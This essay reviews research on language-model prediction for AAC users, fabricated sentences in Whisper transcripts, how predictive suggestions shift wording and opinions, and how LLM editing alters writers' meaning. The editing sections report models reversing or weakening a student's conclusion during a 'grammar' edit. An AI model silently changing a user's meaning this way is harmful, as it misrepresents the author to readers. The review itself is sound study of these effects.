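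At 5 words a minute, a ten-word reply takes two minutes, in which a friend talking at 150 words a minute could say 300 words. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, Gavin Clifton, an author who uses AAC, describes the conversation moving on by three topics while he is still building a sentence. He then deletes it and says nothing, or uses a short or pre-saved sentence instead. Jokes are very hard to make this way because they depend on timing.

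Listeners may also draw the wrong conclusion from the delay. Frisch and colleagues cite evidence that slow replies can give people a worse opinion of an AAC user. Other people may speak for the person, as they did for Harrell and Preece, and change the words. Preparing phrases in advance saves time, but only if the person can guess what the conversation will be about.

### How much time does a language model save?

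Cai and colleagues built SpeakFaster, a typing system, and tested it with people who type by eye gaze. The user types the first letter of each word, so "ishpitb" stands for "I saw him play in the bedroom". A large language model uses these letters and the conversation so far to propose five sentences. The user selects one and the computer speaks it. The researchers had further trained the model on about 1.8 million examples made from public collections of dialogue.

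If the right sentence isn't there, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model predicts again. If only one word is wrong, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can select it and see other words that begin with "b". In the worst case, the user can still write any sentence by typing every word in full. The initials work like a weak signal in a decoder. They rule out "garden" but can't distinguish "bedroom" from "backyard", so the model ranks those two by probability. Unlike most decoders, SpeakFaster lets the user compare five candidates before anyone hears one.

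In a simulation of a user who never made a mistake, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keystrokes and an ordinary predictive keyboard saved 48%. The user would therefore need 34 keystrokes per 100 characters instead of 52, about a third fewer. The paper's abstract reports that SpeakFaster saves 57% more motor actions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Much of the benefit came from context. Given the earlier turns of the conversation, the model found about two thirds of the sentences from their initials alone, about twice as many as it found without those turns.

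Two men with ALS then tried the system. The table gives their speeds in words per minute.

| Typist | Conversation | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | Scripted | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man | Unscripted | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man | Unscripted | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The first man's gain in unscripted conversation was not statistically significant. The second man's usual speed comes from six months of daily life, but his SpeakFaster speed comes from 27 phrases in test conversations with an experimenter. SpeakFaster probably helped both men, but we can't tell from two people how much it would help others.

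Nineteen people who typed by hand on a phone were no faster overall with SpeakFaster. They were about 13% faster with scripted sentences and 10% slower with their own. A man who typed by eye gaze benefited more because each keystroke took him longer. With his usual keyboard, he needed nearly 15 seconds per word. Operating SpeakFaster and reading its proposals took him about 5 seconds per word but saved him roughly 10 seconds of typing. People typing by hand needed only about 2 seconds per word, so they had little time to save. Experiments with able-bodied typists are therefore a poor guide to how much prediction helps someone who types by eye gaze.

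The model was less helpful when the first man chose his own words. When he asked for alternatives to a wrong word, he found the one he wanted 58% of the time in scripted dialogues and 21% of the time in unscripted ones. The researchers attribute this to differences between his vocabulary and that of the training text. SpeakFaster also limited sentences to ten words. Even the faster of the two men communicated far more slowly than people converse.

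### What AAC users say about the trade

Clifton has started using a commercial tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed banter. He knows people worry about whether such a tool will still sound like its user. But he says the man who built every sentence letter by letter while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me", because for many people timing is a large part of personality. This is a good reason not to make the slow, unaided sentence the standard for judging all others. He also says he is still in the early days with the tool, and as a professional writer he may be better than most people at noticing when a phrase isn't his.

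For *At times avuncular and cantankerous, with the reflexes of a mongoose*, Kane, Morris and colleagues (2017) interviewed seven people with ALS and their partners about expressing themselves through AAC. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that AAC users go to great lengths to keep their identity through humour, timing and personalisation. A language model can help a person time a joke but also make its wording more ordinary, so it may both strengthen and weaken their sense of identity.

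Users disagree about whether that exchange is worthwhile. *Why So Serious?* (2024), an earlier study by Weinberg and colleagues, examined humorous comments, which don't work if they arrive late. Under time pressure, some AAC users were willing to give up a degree of authorship for speed. Others worried about authenticity and whether the software would change how they saw themselves.

*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which AAC users tried phrases generated by a language model. They thought the software could save them time and effort, but they wanted its suggestions to match their own style and were wary of seeming lazy or inauthentic. *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from the AAC software company AssistiveWare, mentions a related worry that listeners will unfairly conclude that AAC users' words are not their own. Someone might then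 lose credit even for sentences they typed in full, because a listener who knows about the software can't tell which ones those are.

Weinberg and colleagues provide a much longer record, though of only one person. The lead author has used AAC full-time for over a decade, usually by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. He logged everything he said this way for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on these messages, and he used its suggestions in daily life for three months.

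The logging changed what he said before any model was making suggestions. In the first two weeks, he noticed himself avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour because he didn't want a record of it. The researchers then filtered out another 269 messages, partly for privacy and partly because he didn't trust a model to swear at the right moment and preferred to keep that kind of speech for himself. The paper describes the resulting model as socially "well-behaved".

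The model reproduced his mixture of English and Spanish well, but it sometimes suggested intimate biographical details in the wrong company. So a personal model can sound like someone and still suggest things they wouldn't tell a particular listener. It also can't learn from what they decided not to log. The 269 deleted messages are only about 1.4% of the total, but that figure doesn't include the jokes he never made, which can't be counted.

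He can use a full keyboard, so he can easily ignore a bad suggestion. Someone who needs several seconds for each letter may accept a phrase that he would refuse. Weinberg and colleagues also limit their conclusions to people who can read and check the suggestions. Many AAC users communicate with symbols, and we can learn little from these studies about what they would want.

### Invented sentences in automatic transcripts

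People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, have trouble producing words and may speak with long pauses, false starts and repetitions. Aphasia often affects typing as well, so dictation can be especially useful to them. But dictation software can also add whole sentences that they never said.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia. They ran the recordings through it twice, in April and May 2023, and checked by hand the passages that differed between the two transcripts. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second added a different recipe step. Both additions are likely continuations of a remark about bread and butter.

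The researchers found text that Whisper had invented in its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. When the researchers matched the groups on characteristics such as age and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These are probably underestimates, because the method misses invented text that was the same both times Whisper transcribed a recording. The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. In one, a speaker was describing a boy with an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".

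Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are part of the cause. On average, 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. During a long pause, the software has to produce text from sound with no words in it. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) confirms that Whisper can invent text when a recording contains no speech. But pauses don't explain everything. Among speakers with aphasia, they took up only slightly more of the recordings with invented text (42.4%) than of those without (40.6%).

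The problem is at least partly fixable. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, it still invented text in only 12, nine of them from people with aphasia. Five rival companies' services invented none on the same recordings, but this comparison favours the rivals because the researchers had chosen the recordings because Whisper had failed on them. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a modified version of Whisper, reports no harmful inventions on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though the modified version produced repetitive loops on ten. Its developers could remove the loops by deleting words that lasted less than a twentieth of a second.

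Ordinary errors are far more common than invented text, and they affect some speakers more than others. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services, and all six did worse for people with aphasia. The average word error rate was 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short sentences and struggle to produce words. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may do better.

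Better speech recognition doesn't necessarily close the gap between people with aphasia and other speakers. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) gives Whisper's word error rate as 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for a control group. The researchers' own recogniser reduced these rates to 24.5% and 12.0%, but the gap only narrowed from 13.4 to 12.5 percentage points.

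### Does a speech BCI inherit a narrow idea of normal language?

Finkelstein, in *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces*, expects a similar inequality in speech BCIs. Developers train language models on huge collections of mostly conventional language, and no large collection of AAC users' language exists. A decoder that uses such a model could therefore treat a disabled person's usual phrasing as improbable and replace it. Finkelstein draws on Crip Linguistics, a framework that treats disabled people's ways of using language as legitimate language that needs no correction. On this view, a decoder that makes its user sound more conventional may do harm even when listeners find the result easier to understand.

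Some prospective users share the concern. In interviews by Klein and colleagues, cited by Finkelstein, people with neurological diseases supported personal language models but worried that a model might block their "familiar phrases or idiosyncratic word choices".

The argument is plausible, but Finkelstein doesn't measure the effect in an implant, and dictation errors are only indirect evidence because unusual sounds cause some of them. The network that decodes Harrell's brain signals is trained on his own recordings, so in a system like his the bias would come mainly from the language models. It would also vary between users, because someone who lost their speech to ALS at fifty probably phrases things much like the people whose writing trained those models, while someone who has communicated with symbols since childhood may not.

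In interviews, Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how software should transcribe a sentence full of false starts, which began "H- h- he he wanted to" and ended with a repeated phrase. All six preferred the tidiest version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and strongly agreed that it was closest to what they had meant to say, so for them a transcript of every sound would be less faithful.

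Six people can't represent everyone with aphasia, and some participants in the wider discussions wanted rougher transcripts so they could follow their progress in speech therapy. The six people's preference also doesn't refute Finkelstein, who objects to developers deciding what counts as correct. But it shows that we can't assume a person wants to keep every unusual feature of their speech. Someone might be glad to have a repeated syllable removed but angry if the software removed a dialect word such as "outwith".

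More data from AAC users would help, but their messages partly reflect the devices they used. People who need three or four seconds for each letter tend to leave words out, and Clifton sometimes deletes a sentence because the conversation has moved on. A model trained on such messages could learn to favor short ones, even though the people who wrote them would have liked to say more.

### Is it worse to be late or to be wrong?

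Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that a speech brain-computer interface can misrepresent its user if listeners take the software's mistakes for the user's own speech. The risk is greatest when the mistake is fluent, as many of Whisper's invented sentences are.

Silence can misrepresent a person too. If a woman says nothing while her family discusses moving her to a nursing home, they may think she agrees. Prediction might let her object in time, though in politer words than she would have chosen. Her family would then understand her view much better than if she had finished her exact sentence after they left. In most conversation, then, insisting on exact wording would often do more harm than accepting an imperfect phrase.

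The balance of gains and losses changes when the words go on record. A false sentence in a medical note can mislead people who have never met the patient and can't ask them about it. This is a realistic risk, since hospitals use Whisper, according to an Associated Press report on the text it makes up (Schellmann, 2024).

Human interpreters also guess what a person means, so it would be unfair to compare a language model with a perfect interpreter. But listeners can see that an interpreter is speaking, and the interpreter may notice the person frowning and try again, whereas a device's guess comes out in the user's own voice. Weinberg and colleagues report a concern that language models could reduce co-construction, in which an AAC user and a conversation partner work out a message together. Some people may value that help, while others may prefer a less accurate machine because they can use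 it without a carer in the room, for example to complain about the carer.

Because people differ so much, it makes sense to let users choose between speed and exactness, as Finkelstein recommends. The same person's choice may also change from hour to hour. Clifton wants quick banter with friends, but he also helps run a songwriting group whose members write with eye gaze and switches, without generative AI. He says taking time is part of the group's method. Frisch and colleagues suggest that a person with ALS might want less prediction early in the day and more when tired.

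Fatigue makes this choice harder to interpret. Frisch and colleagues propose that a system could offer longer predictions, even several sentences at once, as the user tires. This would save effort when the user most needs it, but the software would also be guessing the most when the user is least able to check its guesses. A tired person who accepts a sentence may agree with it or may just be too tired to correct it. Frisch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their proposals with AAC users.

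Users also need to know what they give up for the extra speed. They can feel that a conversation is going faster, but they can't count the errors they didn't notice. Frisch and colleagues suggest that users review their own logs and rate how accurate each sentence was and how much control they had over it. A user might happily keep the fast setting if it had altered one sentence in fifty, but not if it had altered one in five. The review would take effort, though, and Weinberg's experience suggests that keeping the logs could change what people say.

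The choice also depends on the listeners. An AAC user may accept the machine's wording only because nobody will wait for theirs. More patient listeners would make it easier for the user to say exactly what they mean, which would help when they are explaining a symptom or arguing about their care. Patience would help less with a joke, which may no longer be funny after two minutes.

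## Does predictive text change what people write?

Several experiments have found that suggestions can change what people write, even though most people who see them can type any word they like in a second or two. An effect is more to be expected among AAC users, who may accept a suggested phrase because spelling out a different one would take a minute or more.

### How a suggestion affects someone who can ignore it

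Predictive text makes the suggested word easier to type. Suppose someone is captioning a photograph of a baseball game. Typing "man" and a space takes four taps, while "hitter" and a space takes seven. If the keyboard suggests "man", that word takes only one tap. The writer can still choose either word, but the more precise one now takes seven times as many taps as the vaguer one, instead of less than twice as many.

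Suggestions also appear while the writer is still looking for words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with AI suggestions, and showed each of them a replay of the session. One participant described pausing to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same person tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Others found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to write one, and some accepted sentences only because they didn't contradict anything they planned to say.

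A longer suggestion also gives the writer something to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". By Maslen and Rainey's test, this person probably owns those sentences, having read and endorsed them. But most of us agree with many sentences that we would never have thought of putting in a particular message, so agreeing with a sentence doesn't show that the person meant to write it.

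### Fewer unexpected words

Early experiments on phrase suggestions did not include writing done without suggestions for comparison. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) did so in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*. They had 109 people each caption 12 photographs on their own touchscreen devices, using a keyboard the researchers had built. They asked for "specific and accurate" captions and offered a 50-cent bonus for the best ones. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photographs and none for another four. For the remaining four, it showed suggestions only when its language model was fairly confident, which the researchers had set to happen about half the time. The model was trained on captions of similar photographs but had no access to the photographs people were describing.

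The researchers counted a word as predictable if the model would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this rule to every caption, including those written with suggestions switched off. Because the count depended only on the finished text, they could compare all three conditions.

| Suggestions shown | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words | Total |
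|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |

With suggestions always on, captions had an average of 1.14 fewer unpredictable words (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60), a loss of about one in six. The number of predictable words rose by only 0.38, which could be chance. So people seem to have mostly left words out rather than replaced them.

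Arnold and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. Someone about to write "on a green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested just before typing "green", taps it, and leaves out the colour. In the captions written without suggestions, they found that the keyboard would have offered at least one such shortcut in 69% of cases. Taking these shortcuts would most often have left out words such as "red", "white" and "small". In another exploratory analysis, people used about three fewer adjectives per ten captions when they wrote with suggestions.

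Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people wrote their longest captions when suggestions were off and they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to save taps, those captions would have been their shortest.

A weakness of this measure is that the same model made the suggestions and was used to determine which words were predictable, so anyone who accepted a suggestion automatically added a predictable word. The missing adjectives are better evidence because a reader could notice their absence without knowing anything about the model, though a caption may be no worse for omitting that a tennis court is green. The suggestions also reduced typing mistakes and made slower typists faster. When the researchers asked which keyboard had been most helpful, the one that always showed suggestions received 206 votes and the one that never did received 20.

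*Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (Arnold, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, found that people writing restaurant reviews used even fewer unexpected words when the keyboard suggested phrases than when it suggested single words. They typed no faster overall, apparently because reading the phrases took up the time they saved.

### Looking for the effect in longer writing

In *The Unexpected Effects of Google Smart Compose on Open-Ended Writing Tasks*, Cummings, Le and colleagues tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that offers to complete sentences in Gmail and Google Docs. They asked 119 people at a US university to write for 25 minutes on whether luck or hard work matters more for success. Of the 114 whose texts were usable, 55 had Smart Compose on and 59 had it off.

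The two groups wrote almost the same amount, an average of 586 words with Smart Compose and 596 without. Both groups' sentences averaged 21 words, and the researchers found no significant difference in vocabulary, sentence structure or reading difficulty. Participants with Smart Compose did use it, accepting an average of 32 suggestions in full and another 14 after editing them.

This null result is useful, but it contradicts the captioning experiment less directly than it seems to. Cummings and colleagues measured the essays' length but not how predictable their words were. Because the essays ranged from 241 to 1,245 words and each group had only about 57 people, the true difference could be anything from about 80 fewer words with Smart Compose to about 60 more. That range includes the 5% reduction found in captions, which would be 30 words in these essays. Participants also spent an average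 of only 12 seconds of the 25 minutes dealing with suggestions, so there was less opportunity for an effect.

A more recent experiment found small changes in wording. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared what 47 people wrote with and without seeing an AI suggestion. After seeing one, they used slightly more of the AI's vocabulary (an overlap of 10.8%, against 9.3% without it), and their sentence structures were closer to the AI's. The similarity in meaning also rose, but not significantly. The standardised effect on meaning (0.26) was nearly as large as the one on vocabulary (0.29), so the suggestions may have changed meaning as well as wording. Most of the influence came from an analytical task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. In a creative task, where it offered only a starting structure, the one significant change was in sentiment.

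### Tone and content

Suggestions can make writing more positive. Arnold found that a standard phrase predictor leaned towards positive phrases even after attempts to balance the reviews it was trained on. People wrote more positive restaurant reviews when the keyboard's suggestions leaned further that way, and more balanced ones when the suggestions leaned negative. This changed the reviews' content, since a reader choosing a restaurant would learn something different. But people generally preferred the positive version, and they tended to reject suggestions as irrelevant when they departed too far from the usual phrases.

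A similar thing happens in conversation. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), by a team at Cornell University, describes two randomised experiments on "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. People who had access to them used more positive language, conversed more efficiently and thought better of each other. But according to Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*, people judged a partner more harshly if they suspected that the partner was using smart replies. Participants formed these suspicions themselves, so finding a partner cold may have made them quicker to suspect smart replies. If suspicion does cause the harsher judgement, though, a person could lose goodwill for a friendly message they typed themselves.

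Word-by-word suggestions can also influence who appears in a story. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) analysed stories by 414 people who continued short openings, such as one about a visit to the doctor, on a phone keyboard. Of these people, 340 received single-word suggestions from a language model. For each story, hidden instructions made the model favour either a stereotypical character, such as a male doctor, or a counter-stereotypical one. The table gives the number of men that participants wrote about for every woman.

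| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

The stereotypical suggestions had no statistically significant effect, despite the jump in the last row. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, and a ratio of 14.7 in a group that small means 44 male presidents and 3 female ones. One or two stories could change it greatly. The counter-stereotypical suggestions had a clear effect in most scenarios where participants chose a character's gender, but men still outnumbered women in all three rows because participants often overrode the suggestions.

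This helps explain how conventional suggestions could affect some writers without noticeably changing the average. Most people were going to write about a male president anyway, so suggesting one changed little. Any effect would have to come from the few who had a woman in mind, and this experiment had too few of them to detect it. The effect of offering "good" to the few people about to type "wistful" would be hard to detect for the same reason.

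Baumler and Daumé also found that suggestions did not change the length of the stories. Arnold and colleagues found that captions became shorter, so that effect may be specific to captions, where leaving out an adjective removes a noticeable share of the text.

### Indian writers with an American-leaning model

If a model learns mostly from one culture's writing, its suggestions will probably suit people from other cultures less well. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from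 GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

The model's suggestions tended to be American, even though the researchers hadn't asked for that. Its most common phrases included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because" in the food task, and "is christmas because" in the festival task. Indian participants relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, taking an average of 53% of their text from them, compared with 42% for Americans.

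Agarwal and colleagues report that the suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. The suggestions affected content, such as the foods participants chose, and also how they described things. Participants who did write about Indian food and festivals described them more as a Western visitor might. This second change is probably harder for a writer to notice. Someone who meant to praise biryani will notice if they have written "pizza" instead, but may not notice that they have started explaining biryani as if to a foreigner.

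The model switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. A writer who types "biryani" in the first few words, before pausing, is therefore likely to get more suitable suggestions for the rest of the piece.

The evidence on similarity is weaker than the number of essays suggests. The researchers used software to turn each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and measured how close the embeddings were. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that with some software this measure mostly tracks text length. That is probably not a serious problem here, because all four groups wrote essays of similar length. A bigger problem is that the statistical tests treat each pair of essays as a separate observation. Only 24 Indian participants wrote without suggestions, but their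 essays form 1,104 pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency also needs qualifying. Suggestions cut the time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not significant. Americans gained more only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indian participants did have to accept more of the model's words to get a similar benefit, which is a disadvantage if those words suit them less well.

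### Can suggestions change what the writer believes?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. These instructions kept steering the model toward its assigned side even when the writer was arguing the opposite.

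The researchers had 500 other people label the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants who had a model wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model.

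After the writing task, participants answered a survey about their own views. Among those who had written unaided, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable model. The critical model had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Both effects were small by the usual standards (about 0.2 standard deviations), and much smaller than the effect on the text, which was about 0.5.

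The researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have made people stick to it. Random assignment still provides good evidence that the suggestions caused the difference between groups, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had believed before the task, and even these answers differed slightly between groups, in line with the suggestions. This is a problem for the test of ownership, because a writer who asks "is this what I've always thought?" may be relying on a memory that the suggestions have already influenced. However, participants may only have been trying to give consistent answers.

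Only 10% of participants noticed that the model's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions supported their views, and 30% noticed when the suggestions opposed them. Most of these writers therefore couldn't have allowed for the model's influence, as Maslen and Rainey's test requires, because they didn't know which way the suggestions were slanted.

The suggestions may also have affected which reasons people gave. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text from 1,291 of these sessions into 20 topics, such as mental health. People who had seen suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted from the model. But the model was continuing what each person had already written. Someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness would see suggestions about loneliness, so the writers' own choice of topic probably explains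 at least part of the link.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) again report a change in attitudes in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, though the team included several of the same researchers. Baumler and Daumé cite work by another group that also found an influence on opinions, especially when suggestions were as long as a paragraph. The effect on belief therefore has some support beyond the original experiment, but it is still the least certain of the effects described here, because a survey shortly after the task doesn't measure whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

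### From paid experiments to everyday writing

Participants in most of these experiments were strangers on the internet who were paid a fixed amount for a single session, so they had good reason to finish quickly. Baumler and Daumé had to warn 28.5% of the participants who received suggestions for accepting more than 90% of the words in a story, which few people would do when writing to a close friend. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the effect on the opinions in the text was nearly twice as large among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. Haste seems to account for some of the influence, but the slower writers were still affected.

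Participants also had little personal stake in the results. Some were only captioning pictures, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views. The effects would probably be weaker in a love letter or a complaint about a landlord. But a lot of ordinary writing is closer to the experiments, because people answer dozens of routine messages in a hurry and don't much mind how they are worded.

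The effect of years of use is harder to determine. People may learn to ignore suggestions, in which case a single session exaggerates the effect. Or they may pick up the suggested phrases and use them even with the feature switched off, so a single session would miss most of the effect. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, most participants already used autocomplete frequently or very frequently, so switching it off for 25 minutes couldn't show how they would have written if they had never used it.

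The effect on wording could well be larger for people who type by eye gaze. At three seconds a letter, typing "hitter" and a space takes 21 seconds, while selecting "man" from a list might take three. A phone user who prefers "hitter" spends only an extra second or two typing it. None of these experiments tested people who type by eye gaze.

Higgs and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the laboratory findings hold in everyday use, partly because keyboard makers have most of the data and little obligation to share it. A phone maker could find out fairly easily by asking for volunteers, switching off their suggestions in randomly chosen weeks, and having the phone count adjectives and unusual words, so that no one's messages had to leave the device.

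## Does editing by a language model change what a writer means?

A writer can ignore a keyboard's suggestions and keep their own sentences, but rewriting replaces sentences they have already finished. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of meaning by running a trial in which people wrote essays with or without a chatbot, and by having language models edit essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed.

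### Essays about money and happiness

In the trial, 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly chose 45 of them to write without a language model. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in any way they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay, while others had it produce the text paragraph by paragraph, so the researchers divided the 55 into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users were those who said the model had produced less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs were consistent with this.

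Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 68 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the unaided group and said they had struggled about as much. Light users' ratings and essays were both similar to those of the unaided group.

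This comparison is weak because participants chose how much to use the model. Someone without a firm opinion about money has more reason to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Random assignment supports only a comparison between all 55 people who had the model and the 45 who didn't. If light users were no more neutral than the unaided group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

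The chat logs that Abdulhai and colleagues print add to the doubt about whether the model changed what writers meant, because they show two heavy users requesting balanced essays. One began by asking for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user then requested an introduction arguing that money is necessary up to a point but can't bring true happiness. The other asked for an objective opening, then a subjective paragraph, then one that respected both. The model may have given them the idea of balance, but the questionnaire before the task didn't ask for their views on money and happiness, so we can't tell whether they had meant to take a side.

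### What happened to 86 student essays

The editing study avoids this problem because the researchers decided how the models would be used. They took 86 opinion pieces about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions: revise the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. They could then compare each model's version with the student's own revision.

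The students kept most of their own vocabulary. On a scale from 0 (the same words, used equally often) to 1 (no words in common), most of their revisions were 0.2 to 0.3 from their drafts. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7. The models' general revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, while the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. Cutting a pronoun can change meaning as well as style. If "I am wary" becomes "concerns remain", the reader no longer knows who is concerned.

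One student wrote that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the conclusion. It kept the conclusion but removed "perhaps".

A careful writer would probably notice that, but a smaller change is easier to miss. Another student ended by calling self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence when revising. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited the judgement to "the near term" and added a call for more testing under good regulation. A third student weighed both sides in the draft and ended warily. When revising, the student argued against making self-driving cars common, while GPT-5 mini's general revision supported continuing to develop them.

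### How minimal were the minimal edits?

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models changed the essays substantially even when asked for minimal edits. But the prompt in their appendix was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so a model that rewrote the whole essay was following its instructions.

The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits. In the main analysis, however, the model also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. The model may have changed some of the argument in response to those comments, though it seems unlikely that an expert asked for the reversed sentence about perks and cons.

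The researchers also tried leaving the comments out. They measured the results with embeddings, as Agarwal and colleagues did. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's moved them by 0.033 and 0.012. The shift was therefore roughly two thirds smaller when the model had only the draft and a request to correct its grammar.

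Embedding distance is an imperfect measure of meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its conclusion but barely change the embedding, while switching from casual to formal wording can change the embedding more without altering the argument. The edited sentences are better evidence that meaning changed, but a few examples can't show how often it happens.

### Stronger models and better instructions

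van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested newer models on 300 personal stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all changed the stories in the same direction when asked to improve them while preserving their meaning. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, and the vocabulary became more varied. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall change by 32% but mostly didn't alter its direction. The instruction was better at preventing embellishment than at keeping the word "I".

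The same embedding software that Abdulhai and colleagues used for some of their analysis gave the stories and their rewrites a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Van Nuenen takes this as evidence that the models changed mainly style. Abdulhai and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of measurement.

Following individual claims is more informative. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Twelve models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5, revised the paragraphs, and another model judged whether each original claim survived.

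When asked only to polish the text, none of the 12 models added doubts that the original didn't support. GPT-6-astra retracted only 0.2% of the claims, even after three rounds. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, it retracted 7.9% of the claims and softened another 38%. Two PhD students checked its edits against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were unnecessary. A retraction can therefore make a paper more accurate and still depart from what its author meant.

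This is good evidence that a current model can polish a paragraph without abandoning its claims, but the models in one of the experiments still softened between 3 and 11% of claims when asked only to polish. Polishing can also make claims too strong. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a small test in which two models were asked to make cautious scientific paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions overstated the evidence or removed cautious wording, and strict rules reduced the share only to about 60%. The paragraphs were artificial, and the word "compelling" encourages exaggeration. But the contrast with Liao and colleagues' results suggests that the request strongly affects whether a claim becomes weaker or stronger.

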